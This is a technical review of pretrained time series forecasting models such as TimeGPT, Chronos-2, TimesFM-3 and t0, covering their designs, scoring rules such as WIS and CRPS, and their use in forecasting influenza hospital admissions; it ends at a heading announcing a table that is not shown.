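# Forecasting with pretrained time series models: transfer, fine-tuning cost, uncertainty and use in health surveillance

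## What a pretrained forecasting model is and what it promises

A time series is a sequence of measurements in order of time, such as the number of patients a hospital admits each week. For most of the field's history, forecasters fitted a statistical model to the series they wanted to predict, and to that series alone. Developers train a time series foundation model ("foundation model" for short) once, on very many series from many fields, including electricity demand, web traffic, retail sales and weather. Users then apply it to series that were not in the training data. The software company Nixtla published TimeGPT, which it called the first such model, in October 2023. Google, Amazon, IBM and Datadog have since built their own, and the French company Mistral joined them in October 2026. *Introducing Timestral* (2026) reports that Mistral's largest forecasting model ranks first on the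 field's three main public benchmarks with 209 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which makes it very small compared with a language model.

### The vocabulary, on one series of hospital admissions

Suppose a health department counts the influenza patients admitted to hospitals in its region each week. It has three years of counts, or 156 numbers. It is early January, and the department wants to forecast admissions for the next four weeks because it has to schedule staff and reserve beds.

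The *context* is the stretch of past values given to the model, which may be all 156 weeks or only the last 52. The *horizon* is how many steps ahead the model forecasts, here four. A *covariate* is another series given to the model to help it forecast. When a covariate's values become available matters a good deal. Wastewater virus measurements exist only up to the present week, while school holiday dates are fixed months ahead. *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026), the announcement of Google's current model, calls series like the wastewater measurements "past covariates" and series like the holiday dates "past-future covariates".

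Any forecast needs something to beat. The usual baseline is the *seasonal naive forecast*, which repeats the value from the same point in the last season. Lecture slides from the University of New Mexico give the general formula; for a horizon shorter than one season it comes down to

$$\hat y_{T+h} = y_{T+h-m},$$

where $T$ is the present week, $h$ the number of weeks ahead and $m$ the length of the season, 52 for a weekly series with a yearly rhythm. If the region admitted 90 patients in a given January week last year, the forecast for that week this year is 90.

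The department cannot work out how many spare beds to hold from a single number. It needs *quantile forecasts*, which are values that the outcome should fall below with a stated probability. Suppose the model puts the 10% quantile at 80 admissions, the 50% quantile (the median) at 100 and the 90% quantile at 130. The range from 80 to 130 is then an 80% *prediction interval*, meaning that the outcome should fall inside it four times in five. This interval extends further above the median than below it, as intervals for outbreak counts often do, because admissions can double but cannot fall below zero.

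Forecast intervals can be very wide in practice. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) forecast between 4,100 and 24,000 national influenza admissions for the week ending February 28, a nearly sixfold range 17 days ahead.

### One series, many series, series from everywhere

The oldest way to forecast the admissions is to fit a model to their past values alone. ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) predicts the next value, or the next change, as a weighted sum of recent values and recent forecast errors. Exponential smoothing, which dates from the 1950s and 1960s, keeps running estimates of a level, a trend and a seasonal pattern. Three smoothing parameters control how fast those estimates change (University of New Mexico, *Exponential smoothing*). Higher settings give the most recent week more weight.

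The problem is the small sample, because three years of weekly counts contain only three winters and therefore only three examples of how an influenza season peaks. Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020), in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, argue that even basic linear models will overfit a single series, fitting its random variation as well as its pattern. Forecasters have compensated by adding knowledge by hand (a seasonal shape, calendar effects, outside variables), which takes skilled work on every series.

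Montero-Manso and Hyndman call this approach *local*. A *global* approach pools many series and fits a single forecasting function to all of them, so a global model for the department would learn from the admissions of all fifty regions. They prove that this is no more restrictive than the local approach, even though one function has to serve regions that behave differently. A forecasting function takes a series' past as input and returns a forecast of its future. As long as no two regions have identical pasts, one function can give each region the same forecast that the region's own model would have given. If two pasts were identical, a local method would fit the same model to both, so a single function could still match its forecasts.

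The proof assumes that the function takes the whole past as input, which matters later for choosing a context. If two regions have the same data for the last ten weeks but different data for the year before, a global function limited to ten weeks must give them the same forecast. Global models therefore need longer contexts than local models to match their forecasts.

That a global function exists does not mean that training will find it. The case for pooling rests on a second result, about the gap between the error on the data used for fitting and the error on new data. Let a method choose one function from a finite set $\mathcal{H}$ on the evidence of $N$ independent observations, with errors scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

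$$E_{out} < E_{in} + \sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal{H}| + \log(2/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

A global method makes this choice once. A local method makes it for every series, so with fifty regions it is in effect choosing among $|\mathcal{H}|^{50}$ combinations, and the term $\log|\mathcal{H}|$ becomes fifty times as large. To put illustrative numbers on it, take 1,000 candidate functions, count each region as one observation and set $\delta$ to 0.05. The permitted gap is about 0.33 for the global method and about 1.87 for the local one, which is no guarantee at all when errors cannot exceed 1. A global model can thus be far more elaborate than any of the local models it replaces and still be less prone to overfitting. (Fifty regions in the same influenza season are not independent, of course, so the pooled sample is worth less than its count.)

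Montero-Manso and Hyndman found that even plain linear models, fitted by least squares to all series at once, gave competitive accuracy on benchmark data, and that pooling worked even on mixed collections of series with no obvious relation. The second finding makes pretraining across fields plausible, because if unrelated series can improve each other's forecasts, there is little reason to pool only series from the same field.

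The theory covers global methods, which are trained on a pool that includes the series to be forecast. The department's admissions were not in the pool on which Google or Nixtla trained their foundation models. The bound would still apply if the admissions were a random draw from the same population as the pretraining series, but nobody can establish that in advance for a particular series. Whether pretraining helps therefore has to be tested.

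### Transfer learning, and what it is supposed to save

The usual name for carrying over what a model has learned is transfer learning. Garza, Challu and Mergenthaler-Canseco (2023), in *TimeGPT-1*, the paper that introduced Nixtla's model, define it for forecasting. A forecasting model is a function $f_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$, whose task is to estimate the distribution of the future values given the past ones and the covariates:

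$$\mathbb{P}\left(\mathbf{y}_{[t+1:t+h]} \mid \mathbf{y}_{[0:t]}, \mathbf{x}_{[0:t+h]}\right) = f_\theta\left(\mathbf{y}_{[0:t]}, \mathbf{x}_{[0:t+h]}\right).$$

Here $\mathbf{y}$ is the series to forecast, $h$ is the horizon and $\mathbf{x}$ is the covariates, which extend to $t+h$ because some are known in advance. Transfer learning means pretraining the model on a (usually large) source dataset $D_s$ to improve its performance on a new task with a target dataset $D_t$. In the hospital case, $D_s$ is the developer's collection and $D_t$ is the 156 weekly counts.

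There are two ways to transfer the model from source to target. In a *zero-shot forecast*, the department gives the model its counts as context and uses the output without changing the pretrained parameters. In *fine-tuning*, the department first trains the pretrained model further on its own counts. The definition includes improvement only as an aim. A model can transfer badly, in which case pretraining does not improve the forecasts and may make them worse.

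With a pretrained model, users may need less data of their own. If a region began counting eight months ago, a model fitted to its series alone cannot estimate a yearly pattern. A pretrained model has at least learned something about how other series rise, level off and fall. It can also reduce the department's work. Zhang, Ansari and colleagues (2026), in *From Big Time Series Forecasting to Foundation Models for Structured Data*, list what a production forecasting system has required until now: building input features, selecting a model and tuning it to the domain. With a pretrained model, assembling the context and running the model replace much of this work. Forecasts can also be quick because the model doesn't have to be fitted first. Garza and colleagues report a time per series close to that of the seasonal naive forecast.

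None of this means that the forecasts are more accurate. In *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, the statistician Rob Hyndman (2026) writes that foundation models are a real change in how organisations produce forecasts, but "not yet a demonstrated shift in how accurate forecasts are in general". He has written a textbook with the three people behind TimeGPT, so he is not hostile to the field. His main complaint is that its papers tend to compare their models with poorly implemented statistical methods, or with a selective handful of them. Judging such comparisons takes some knowledge of the scores they use.

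### Scores for a single number

The *mean absolute scaled error*, or MASE, divides a forecast's average error by the average error of a naive forecast on the past data. For a seasonal series the section *Evaluating forecast accuracy* in Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's textbook uses the seasonal naive forecast, which gives

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{h}\sum_{j=1}^{h}|y_{T+j}-\hat y_{T+j}|}{\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}|y_t-y_{t-m}|}.$$

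Both parts of the ratio are in admissions, so the units cancel and one can average the ratio across large and small regions. A value below 1 means the forecast did better than the seasonal naive forecast typically did on the past data.

The denominator is an average over the past because the naive forecast is occasionally almost exactly right. Dividing each error by the naive forecast's error for the same week would then mean dividing by nearly zero. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), who proposed the MASE in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, point out that these same-week ratios have an undefined mean and infinite variance.

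Suppose the model's median forecast for the department's week was 100 admissions, the seasonal naive forecast was 90, and the actual number was 150. If the seasonal naive forecast has missed by 40 admissions on average in the past, the model's scaled error is 50/40, or 1.25, which looks like a failure. But the seasonal naive forecast missed this week by 60, so the model's error relative to that forecast's was 50/60, or 0.83. Both ratios are correct, and papers use both kinds. The first compares the model's error with the seasonal naive forecast's average past error, and the second compares the two forecasts' errors in the same week.

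### Scores for a whole distribution

Start with a single quantile. The *quantile loss* for a forecast $q$ of the $\tau$ quantile, when the outcome is $y$, is

$$L_\tau(q,y) = \left(\mathbf{1}(y \le q) - \tau\right)(q-y),$$

where $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For the 90% quantile, each admission above the forecast costs 0.9 and each admission below it costs 0.1. Raising $q$ slightly saves 0.9 per admission whenever the outcome lies above and costs 0.1 whenever it lies below. The two balance exactly when the outcome has a 90% chance of lying below, so a forecaster who wants a low expected loss does best to state the quantile she really believes in. Scores with this property are called *proper*.

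Public health agencies mostly collect forecasts as intervals. For that format Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, recommend building on the *interval score*. For a central interval from $l$ to $u$ with nominal level $1-\alpha$ it is

$$IS_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)\,\mathbf{1}(y<l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\,\mathbf{1}(y>u).$$

The score penalizes the width of the interval and, if the outcome falls outside, adds a penalty proportional to the distance from the interval. This second penalty is steeper at higher levels. The department's 80% interval ran from 80 to 130, so $\alpha$ is 0.2 and the penalty rate is 10. With an outcome of 150, the score is 50 for the width plus 10 × 20 for the miss, or 250.

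The *weighted interval score* (WIS) combines $K$ such intervals with the error of the median $m$:

$$WIS = \frac{1}{K+\frac12}\left(\tfrac12\,|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,IS_{\alpha_k}\right).$$

With one interval, the department's forecast scores (0.5 × 50 + 0.1 × 250)/1.5 = 33.3 admissions, where lower is better. Of this, 16.7 comes from the median's error, 13.3 from the outcome falling above the interval, and 3.3 from the interval's width.

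The quantile losses give the same number. The 10% quantile at 80 contributes 0.1 × 70 = 7, the median at 100 contributes 0.5 × 50 = 25, and the 90% quantile at 130 contributes 0.9 × 20 = 18. Their mean is 16.7, and twice that is 33.3. Bracher and colleagues show that this identity holds in general, so a model trained to minimise quantile loss is in effect trained to minimise the WIS. Sources follow different conventions, so one should check them before comparing figures. The 2014 Global Energy Forecasting Competition used a score half the size of the WIS, and an earlier preprint of the Bracher paper weighted the median differently, which would give 37.5 in this example.

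A wider interval of 60 to 160 around the same median would have improved the department's score from 33.3 to 23.3. But in a week with 105 admissions, the wide interval would have scored 8.3 and the narrow one 5.0. Over many weeks, the WIS favours the narrowest intervals that still reflect the model's real uncertainty.

With more and more evenly spaced intervals, the WIS approaches the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), which scores the complete forecast distribution. If $F(x)$ is the probability that the forecast gives to an outcome of at most $x$, then

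$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left(F(x)-\mathbf{1}(x\ge y)\right)^2 dx.$$

The CRPS measures how far the forecast's cumulative curve lies from a step at the observed value. For a single-number forecast, the CRPS and the WIS both equal the absolute error. A forecast of just "100" from the department's model would have scored 50. The interval also missed the observed value, but it scored much better because it extended upwards.

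Not everyone would want to give a forecast credit for coming close. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count that turns out to be 190. Forecast F has a mean of 60 and a wide spread; forecast G has a mean of 80 and a narrower one. F does slightly better on the logarithmic score, an older measure that uses only the probability a forecast gave to the exact outcome. G does better on the WIS, with 87.8 against 103.9 (lower is better), because its quantiles lie nearer to 190. If the count is hospital beds, planners using the 95% quantile would have prepared 128 beds under G and 118 under F. Both are far too few, but it is hard to argue that F was more useful. Bracher and colleagues allow that the logarithmic score may suit better where a single badly misguided forecast could do serious harm.

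*EpiFlow* (2026), a study of forecasting from wastewater signals, calls the weighted interval score (WIS) the de facto standard among epidemic forecasters. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which gathered forecasts from many teams in the United States, computed it from 23 quantiles between 1% and 99%, which gave the median and eleven intervals. TimesFM-3 produces nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%, so a user who needs a 95% interval has to get it some other way.

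Since the WIS is in the units of the data, populous regions dominate a plain average. *EpiFlow* therefore also uses a relative version. It takes the ratio of mean scores for each pair of models, then gives each model the geometric mean of its ratios. Benchmarks for general forecasting instead divide each model's score by that of the seasonal naive forecast. The Forecasting Company's *Introducing t0-beta* (2026) lists TimesFM-3's results on GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark with 97 test configurations, as 0.667 times the seasonal naive forecast's MASE and 0.456 times its CRPS.

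*Coverage* is the simplest of these measures. It is the share of outcomes that fell inside the prediction intervals, so it has to be calculated over many forecasts. *EpiFlow* calculates it across locations on a single date. If 34 of 50 regions landed inside their 80% intervals, coverage that week was 68%, and the intervals were too narrow or in the wrong place. Forecasts have good *calibration* when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Coverage alone is a poor target because a forecaster can reach exactly 80% by issuing far too wide an interval four weeks out of five and one that misses the outcome in the fifth. The WIS penalizes both kinds of interval.

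### TimeGPT in 2023

TimeGPT is a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, though Nixtla did not build it from one. A transformer's central operation, attention, computes for each position in a sequence how much weight every other position should get. TimeGPT has an encoder, which turns the context into an internal representation, and a decoder, whose output a final linear layer maps to the forecast window. Nixtla trained it to minimise forecasting error. (Its prediction intervals come from a separate step, which uses the model's past errors on the series at hand.)

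The training collection held over 100 billion data points from publicly available series in finance, economics, demographics, healthcare, weather, energy, web traffic, sales, transport and other fields. Nixtla left most series raw, apart from standardizing their format and filling in missing values.

For the test, Garza and colleagues took over 300,000 further series that, they write, the model had never seen. They compared zero-shot forecasts from TimeGPT with statistical models fitted to each series, and with machine learning models trained globally on all the test series of the same frequency. The measure was a relative mean absolute error: the sum of all errors divided by the sum of the seasonal naive forecast's errors over the same dates. Some of the results:

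| Method | Monthly | Weekly | Daily | Hourly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Exponential smoothing (ETS) | 0.942 | 1.079 | 0.944 | 0.998 |
| Theta (statistical) | 0.839 | 1.061 | 0.841 | 1.163 |
| LightGBM (decision trees) | 1.050 | 0.993 | 2.506 | 0.733 |
| NHITS (neural network) | 0.738 | 0.883 | **0.788** | 0.829 |
| TimeGPT, zero-shot | **0.727** | **0.878** | 0.804 | 0.852 |

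*Relative mean absolute error by frequency of the data; lower is better, and bold marks the best of all methods tested where it is a neural network.*

TimeGPT came first on monthly and weekly data, second to NHITS on daily data, and third on hourly data, where LightGBM won clearly with a score of 0.733. TimeGPT's margins over NHITS were small, 0.011 on monthly series and 0.005 on weekly ones, and the paper gives no measure of their uncertainty. But NHITS had been trained on the series used in the test, and TimeGPT had not. Matching NHITS without that training was a considerable result in 2023, and is stronger evidence for pretraining than the first places.

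The results in the table have several limitations. Garza and colleagues disclose neither the list of training datasets nor the size of the model, so outsiders cannot check whether the model had seen the test series in training. They scored only the last forecast window of each series, which means one unusual period could skew the whole comparison. For weekly data that window was a single step, so each series had only one error and the table's weekly columns for absolute and squared error are identical. The weekly score of 0.878, which would interest a health department, therefore covers only the next week, but the department wants four weeks of forecasts.

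The measure also adds up raw errors across series before dividing, so a series with values in the millions outweighs thousands of series with values in the tens. A series of weekly admissions in one region, with values in the tens or hundreds, would therefore have little effect on the result.

The paper omits ARIMA and Prophet, a popular forecasting tool from Facebook, on the ground that they took too long to compute. LightGBM scores 2.506 on daily data, almost the same as forecasting each series' historical average (2.509). This suggests a poor set-up more than a weak method, and is the kind of problem Hyndman complains about. The section for comparison with other foundation models contains only the words "Work in progress."

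### The versions of TimeGPT on offer now

Nixtla no longer sells the model in that table to its main customers. Microsoft's model catalogue lists Azure AI Foundry's *TimeGPT-1* as a legacy model for testing or benchmarking. Azure AI Foundry's *TimeGPT-1-long-horizon*, a variant for forecasts longer than one season, has the same basic architecture.

*TimeGPT 2* (Tran, 2025) announced the second generation in October 2025 as a private preview of three models: a small one for limited hardware, a standard one, and a "pro" version for the highest accuracy. TimeGPT-2.1 had followed by early February 2026, when Digital Media Net carried a company press release that listed it among recent releases. Nixtla's *TimeGPT 2.1* describes the model as the first in the family to forecast several series jointly. It also needs less history than its predecessors and never produces negative values, both of which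 would suit a short series of counts.

Less public evidence is available on the accuracy of TimeGPT-2 and 2.1 than on that of the 2023 model. Tran states an improvement of "up to 60%" over the previous generation, which is a best case rather than an average. Nixtla provides its benchmark results for both models only on request, and it is better for prospective users to run their own tests.

TimeGPT models are available through a paid service or a private installation. Nixtla's *Quickstart (TimeGPT-2)* lists four that Python users can call (mini, pro, lab and 2.1). Under its instructions as of May 2026, users still had to confirm with the company that their account had access, and send requests to a separate preview address with an API key (a password for programs). Microsoft's catalogue is less restrictive. Azure AI Foundry's *TimeGPT-2.1* and *TimeGPT-2-mini* list those two models as generally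 available on Microsoft's servers. For users of R, a statistical language common in epidemiology, Menchero (2026) maintains a package that sends data to Nixtla's service and returns the forecasts. Version 1.0.0 came out in June 2026.

Organisations that cannot send their data out can run the software on their own machines. By November 2026 Nixtla was selling TimeGPT mainly as part of a larger product, the Nixtla Engine, which offers more than 200 forecasting models through one interface. Nixtla's Python client also gives access to Amazon's Chronos and Google's TimesFM, so customers can compare TimeGPT with these competitors on their own series.

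## Choosing a model: how it reads a series and produces a forecast

Most current foundation models produce a forecast in five steps. They rescale the numbers, cut the series into units, run the units through a neural network, compute an output for each future week and convert that output back into admissions. Designs differ at every step, and some differences determine whether a model can use a health department's data.

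### From 104 weekly counts to a forecast

*t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) describes the full process by which The Forecasting Company's t0 model family reads a series and produces a forecast. Suppose the department gives t0 its last two years of admissions as 104 weekly counts.

The first step is rescaling. A region may admit 50 patients a week while an electricity series runs into the millions, and one network has to handle both. For each week $t$, t0 takes the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of all values up to that week and computes

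$$\tilde y_t = \operatorname{arcsinh}\left(\frac{y_t-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}\right).$$

The arcsinh function leaves small numbers almost unchanged and compresses large ones roughly as a logarithm does. If weekly admissions have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 40, a week with 150 admissions is 2.25 standard deviations above the mean and becomes 1.55. A week with 1,000 admissions is 23.5 standard deviations above the mean and becomes only 3.85, so a single extreme week cannot dominate the input.

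Next, t0 cuts the series into *patches*, blocks of 32 consecutive values, each read as one unit. Since 104 is not a multiple of 32, t0 adds 24 empty weeks at the start to make 128, or 4 patches. A mask marks the empty and missing weeks so that a missing report isn't treated as zero admissions. A small network then turns each patch into a *token*, which is a vector of 512 numbers in t0-alpha, the smaller model.

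The model receives no dates and no indication that the data are weekly, so the yearly pattern must come from the context, which here contains only two winters, or from a covariate such as the week of the year.

The tokens pass through 24 layers of attention. A final block turns the last token into quantiles for the next 32 weeks, of which the department needs four. These are still on the compressed scale, and t0 converts them back with the mean and standard deviation of the present week $T$:

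$$\hat y_{T+h} = \mu_T + \sigma_T \sinh(\hat{\tilde y}_{T+h}).$$

If the 90% quantile is 1.2, the forecast is 60 + 40 × 1.51, or about 120 admissions. Because the scaling stops at the present week, the network itself has to predict any change of level, for instance at the start of an influenza season. The formula can also produce negative forecasts. A 10% quantile of −1.3, for example, converts to about −8 admissions. The Forecasting Company's *tfc-t0*, the software package for these models, has optional settings that clip such forecasts at zero and round them to whole numbers.

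### Values as words, or patches

Amazon's first Chronos model treated each week as a separate token. TS-Arena's *Models*, the catalogue of a site that compares forecasting models, describes how Chronos converted values into a fixed vocabulary and trained language models on the result. In effect, it sorted the rescaled values into bins and used each bin's number as a word, then predicted the next value as a language model predicts the next word. Amazon could therefore reuse language-model designs with few changes. However, binning loses some information because two counts in the same bin become indistinguishable, and the usual training loss for words does not reward choosing a neighbouring bin over a distant one.

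Treating each value as a token also makes sequences long. Full attention compares every token with every token, so 104 weekly values give 10,816 pairs as single tokens but only 16 when grouped into 4 patches. Either amount of computation is trivial for the department. For a context of 8,192 values, the longest that Meyer and colleagues used, single tokens give about 67 million pairs and patches give 65,536. *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words* (2022), which set out patching for transformers, notes that patching lets a model read a longer history within the same memory. Amazon moved to patches with Chronos-Bolt, which is about 250 times as fast as the original, according to TS-Arena.

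The best patch size seems to depend on how the model's attention works. In an *encoder-only* model such as Chronos-2, every patch can draw on every other patch, while in a *decoder-only* model such as TimesFM-3, a patch can draw only on itself and earlier ones (causal attention). In *Investigating the effects of the patch size in Time Series Foundation Models*, Yehya, Pantea and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds of model with different patch sizes, using the same data and number of steps. The encoder-only models improved steadily as patches shrank from 64 values to 8. The decoder-only models did best overall with patches of 64, although patches of 16 gave the most wins on MASE at short horizons and patches of 128 did best at longer ones.

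Halving the patch size from 16 values to 8 doubled the training compute of the encoder-only model for a modest gain. The best decoder-only model needed about an eighth of the training compute of the best encoder-only one. Users cannot change the patch size of a released model, so these results are mainly a reason to be wary of models with very large patches when the horizon is short. The decoder-only results also reflect both patch size and the number of generation rounds. Yehya and colleagues used the same patch size for input and output, so smaller patches required more rounds to cover the same horizon, which has a drawback of its own.

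### One step at a time, or the whole horizon at once

A model that predicts only the next unit has to forecast further ahead in rounds. It predicts one unit, appends the prediction to the context as though it were an observation, and predicts again. The first Chronos worked this way, so a four-week forecast took four rounds.

Errors accumulate from round to round. Suppose admissions stay at 100 and the model overshoots by 5% in every round. It forecasts 105 for the first week, then treats 105 as an observation and forecasts 110 for the second, followed by 116 and 122. Each forecast is only 5% too high given its input, but by the fourth week the error is 22%. The model also never received forecasts as input during training, when the history was always real.

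Patches reduce the number of rounds. With 32-value patches, the department's four-week forecast fits in the first patch, so the problem hardly arises. A one-week forecast of sensor readings taken every five minutes has 2,016 values, or 63 patches, and there is good reason to avoid running 63 rounds.

Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues (2026), in *Toto 2.0*, give slowness and compounding errors as the reasons why Datadog dropped this kind of generation from its model. Toto 2.0 instead uses *contiguous patch masking*, a method from TiRex, a model by the Austrian company NXAI. During training, the developers blank out runs of consecutive patches, and the model learns to predict several patches ahead from what remains. To make a forecast, the software appends blank patches for the whole horizon and the network fills them all in one pass. t0 and TimesFM-3 use the same method, and Chronos-2 also forecasts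 many patches in one pass. No forecast becomes an input, so an error in the first week cannot feed into the fourth. (The fourth week is still harder to predict.)

*Timestral*, the technical report on Mistral's models (Petralia, Gavaudan and colleagues, 2026), identifies a weakness in this method. A patch blanked out to train one forecast is also missing from the context of every later forecast in the same training sequence. Timestral therefore uses separate tokens for the positions to be forecast and leaves the observed history intact, which roughly doubles the number of tokens in training.

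The number of steps a model can forecast in a single pass is also limited. t0, Timestral and Chronos-2 can produce up to 1,024 steps at once, but t0-alpha's training never blanked more than 512, so the second half of its range is extrapolation. Khwaja and colleagues found Toto 2.0 generally stable up to about 768 steps on synthetic signals. Beyond the limit, all of these models return to working in rounds, with much larger blocks. Toto 2.0 and Timestral feed the median of each block back into the context. This takes little compute, but the next block is forecast as if the median had really occurred. t0 and Chronos-2 continue along several paths, one for each quantile, which takes more compute but carries the uncertainty into later blocks.

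### What comes out: paths, mixtures or quantiles

A *sampled path* is one possible sequence of future values, such as 104, 118, 131 and 125 admissions over the next four weeks. To generate one, the software draws a value from the model's distribution for the next step, appends it to the series and repeats for each later step. With several hundred paths, the department can estimate the probability of events it cares about.

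The distribution for each step can come from a *parametric mixture*, a formula whose parameters the network outputs. The first version of Toto, described in *This Time is Different* (2025), used a weighted combination of Student-t distributions, which are bell-shaped curves with heavier tails than the normal distribution. Khwaja and colleagues report that this output became numerically unstable as they trained larger models and diverged when predictions came close to zero.

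Toto 2.0, like most current models, outputs *fixed quantiles* instead. The developers choose the probability levels in advance and train the network with the quantile loss, without assuming any formula for the distribution. If the network predicted each quantile separately, its 80% quantile could be above its 90% quantile. t0 prevents this by predicting the lowest quantile and adding a positive amount to get each higher one. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) describes a similar construction for PatchTST-FM, an IBM model with 99 quantiles. Toto 2.0 sorts its quantiles after predicting them.

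The choice of quantile levels matters to anyone who has to submit forecasts in a set format. The lowest and highest levels in Toto 2.0, as in TimesFM-3, are 10% and 90%. Timestral has 21 levels: 1%, every fifth percent from 5% to 95%, and 99%. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub used these 21 plus 2.5% and 97.5%, the two ends of a 95% interval. To match that format, the department would have to interpolate those two levels with Timestral, or extrapolate them and the 1%, 5%, 95% and 99% levels with TimesFM-3.

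Quantiles, unlike sampled paths, also don't show how the weeks move together, because each one refers to a single week. Suppose the median is 100 and the 90% quantile is 130 in each of the next four weeks, and the department wants a 90% quantile for the four-week total. Adding the four quantiles gives 520, which is right only if the weeks move together perfectly. If the weeks were independent and normally distributed, the answer would be 460. For influenza admissions the answer lies somewhere in between, and the quantiles alone are not enough to calculate it. A department that buys supplies for a whole month may therefore be better off using paths or forecasting the monthly total directly.

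### How related series and covariates enter

Early foundation models read one series at a time. According to *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for forecasts under changed covariates, these models had to be fine-tuned for each task to use covariates, while the newest models infer a covariate's effect from the context alone.

*Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon's current model does this. The department's data would form a grid with one row each for admissions, wastewater measurements and school holidays, and one column for each patch. The network alternates between two kinds of layer. One applies attention along each row, so that the model can use each series' own past. The other applies *group attention* down each column, so that the model can combine information from different series about the same period. The user decides which series form a group. With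 all fifty regions in one group, an early rise in one can change the forecast for its neighbours, whereas with each region in its own group, the model forecasts each one separately.

The grid also covers the forecast horizon, where the holiday row contains known values and the admissions and wastewater rows contain zeros, with a mask that marks them as unknown. If admissions fell during past school holidays, the network can apply the same pattern to the next one without changing its parameters. But three years of data contain only a few examples of each holiday, so this may not help the department much.

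Covariates with known future values are harder to handle in decoder-only models, because causal attention stops a token from using anything later than itself. TimesFM-3 therefore builds each token of such a covariate from the current patch and the patches after it, which Jain and Sen call a "lookahead" strategy. t0, TiRex-2 and Timestral process these covariates both forwards and backwards in time, but block them from using the series to be forecast. Training sequences contain the real future, so without this block the holiday row could pick up admissions from a later patch and pass them back to an earlier one. The model would then learn to copy the answer, which isn't available in a real forecast.

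Covariates can be worth including. Meyer and colleagues report that covariates known in advance raised t0-alpha's skill score by 6.3 percentage points on the benchmark tasks that had them, compared with 2.7 points on tasks with past covariates only. The gains were largest where the covariate plausibly drives the outcome. Some covariates treated as known in advance are themselves forecasts. Weather is a standard example, and errors in the weather forecast carry over into the admissions forecast.

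### Two other designs: recurrent networks and tables

TiRex uses a recurrent network, the xLSTM, instead of a transformer. The network reads the patches in order and updates a fixed-size summary with each one. Podest, Pichler and colleagues (2026) show in *TiRex-2* that processing a new patch therefore takes the same amount of computation however long the history is, while a transformer's computation grows with its context. They streamed 32 million time steps through the model and saw no sign that the forecasts drifted. To forecast several series together, TiRex-2 adds layers of attention across series, which more than double its 38.4 million active parameters.

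The review *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains that TiRex treats future patches as missing values, so its errors do not feed back into its input. However, the network must still step through the horizon one patch at a time, whereas a transformer fills it in one call. Updates that take a constant amount of computation would suit a factory with thousands of sensors but don't help a department that receives one number a week. The free model may not include them either, since the copy of its documentation on AlphaNeural lists streaming as a feature of a separate Pro version.

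TabPFN-TS treats forecasting as filling in missing values in a table. Each week is a row, with a column for admissions and columns for features such as the week of the year, a running index and school holidays. The rows for the 104 past weeks are complete, while those for the next four weeks are missing admissions. A model with 11 million parameters, pretrained on tables, fills in the missing values. TS-Arena notes that this model had no pretraining on time series. *CovNovBench* (2026), a benchmark for unfamiliar covariate values, uses another table model, TabICL-v2, in the same way. The model takes past covariates and outcomes as examples and predicts from the future covariates, with no further training on the series.

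Any variable known in advance can be added to this format as another column. Wastewater measurements are harder to include because the rows for the next four weeks would have no value in that column. The department could enter each measurement four weeks late, but it would then discard the most recent measurements, which are probably the most useful.

### What the models learned from

Developers draw their real training series largely from the same public collections. t0-alpha's real data come from the pretraining part of GIFT-Eval, 89 datasets on energy, cloud computing, transport, sales, climate, healthcare and other fields. *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)*, Google Research's documentation for TimesFM-3, lists the same collection, minus the datasets that overlap with another benchmark, plus Wikipedia page views up to November 2023. Datadog, however, trained Toto 2.0 only on measurements from its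 own computer systems and on synthetic series, because the best mixtures in its trials with a small model contained no public data.

The synthetic share of training data has grown quickly. According to Petralia and colleagues, it was 10% of the training series for the first Chronos, 20% of the mix for the first TimesFM and about a third of the series for TiRex. It is 57.5% for Toto 2.0. Mistral pretrained Timestral on synthetic series alone, then added real ones in a shorter second stage.

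One reason to train on artificial data is that most public series come without covariates or related series, so a model cannot learn from them how one series affects another. Ansari and colleagues therefore generate single series with random trends, seasonal patterns and statistical processes such as exponential smoothing, and then link them. Some links are immediate, as when a heatwave raises sales in every shop, while others are delayed, and their example is infections that lead to a wave of hospital admissions. Chronos-2 learned to use covariates entirely from such data. The training data for t0 also include covariates with no effect on the outcome, so that the model learns to ignore useless inputs.

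The other reason is control over what the model treats as possible. Petralia and colleagues explain this with Bayesian statistics. Let $f$ stand for the unknown process that generates a series. The ideal forecast averages over all processes that could have produced the observed past:

$$p(\text{future} \mid \text{past}) = \int p(\text{future} \mid \text{past}, f)\; p(f \mid \text{past})\; df.$$

The training data determine which processes the model's forecasts allow for and how much weight each gets, which in Bayesian terms is the *prior*. Suppose admissions have risen for three weeks, and that some training series with such a rise went on to double while others peaked and fell back. The model's upper quantiles reflect how often each happened. If the developers had left out every series that doubled, the model would have little basis for a high upper quantile, and its intervals would be too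 narrow. Too many erratic series would widen the intervals even for regular data. Some developers pretrain on simulated epidemics for this reason.

Training data may matter more than architecture. Red Hat Research Quarterly describes a project that tested this with PatchTST-FM, a deliberately ordinary transformer with no modifications for time series. In Meyer and colleagues' comparison, IBM's version of PatchTST-FM ranked second on GIFT-Eval, behind TimesFM-3. Someone choosing a model can reasonably give more weight to whether its training data included series like their own than to whether its architecture is new.

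### The models on offer in late 2026

The table lists the main models from newest to oldest. t0-gamma, whose software came out in mid-October 2026, has replaced t0-beta as The Forecasting Company's most recent model.

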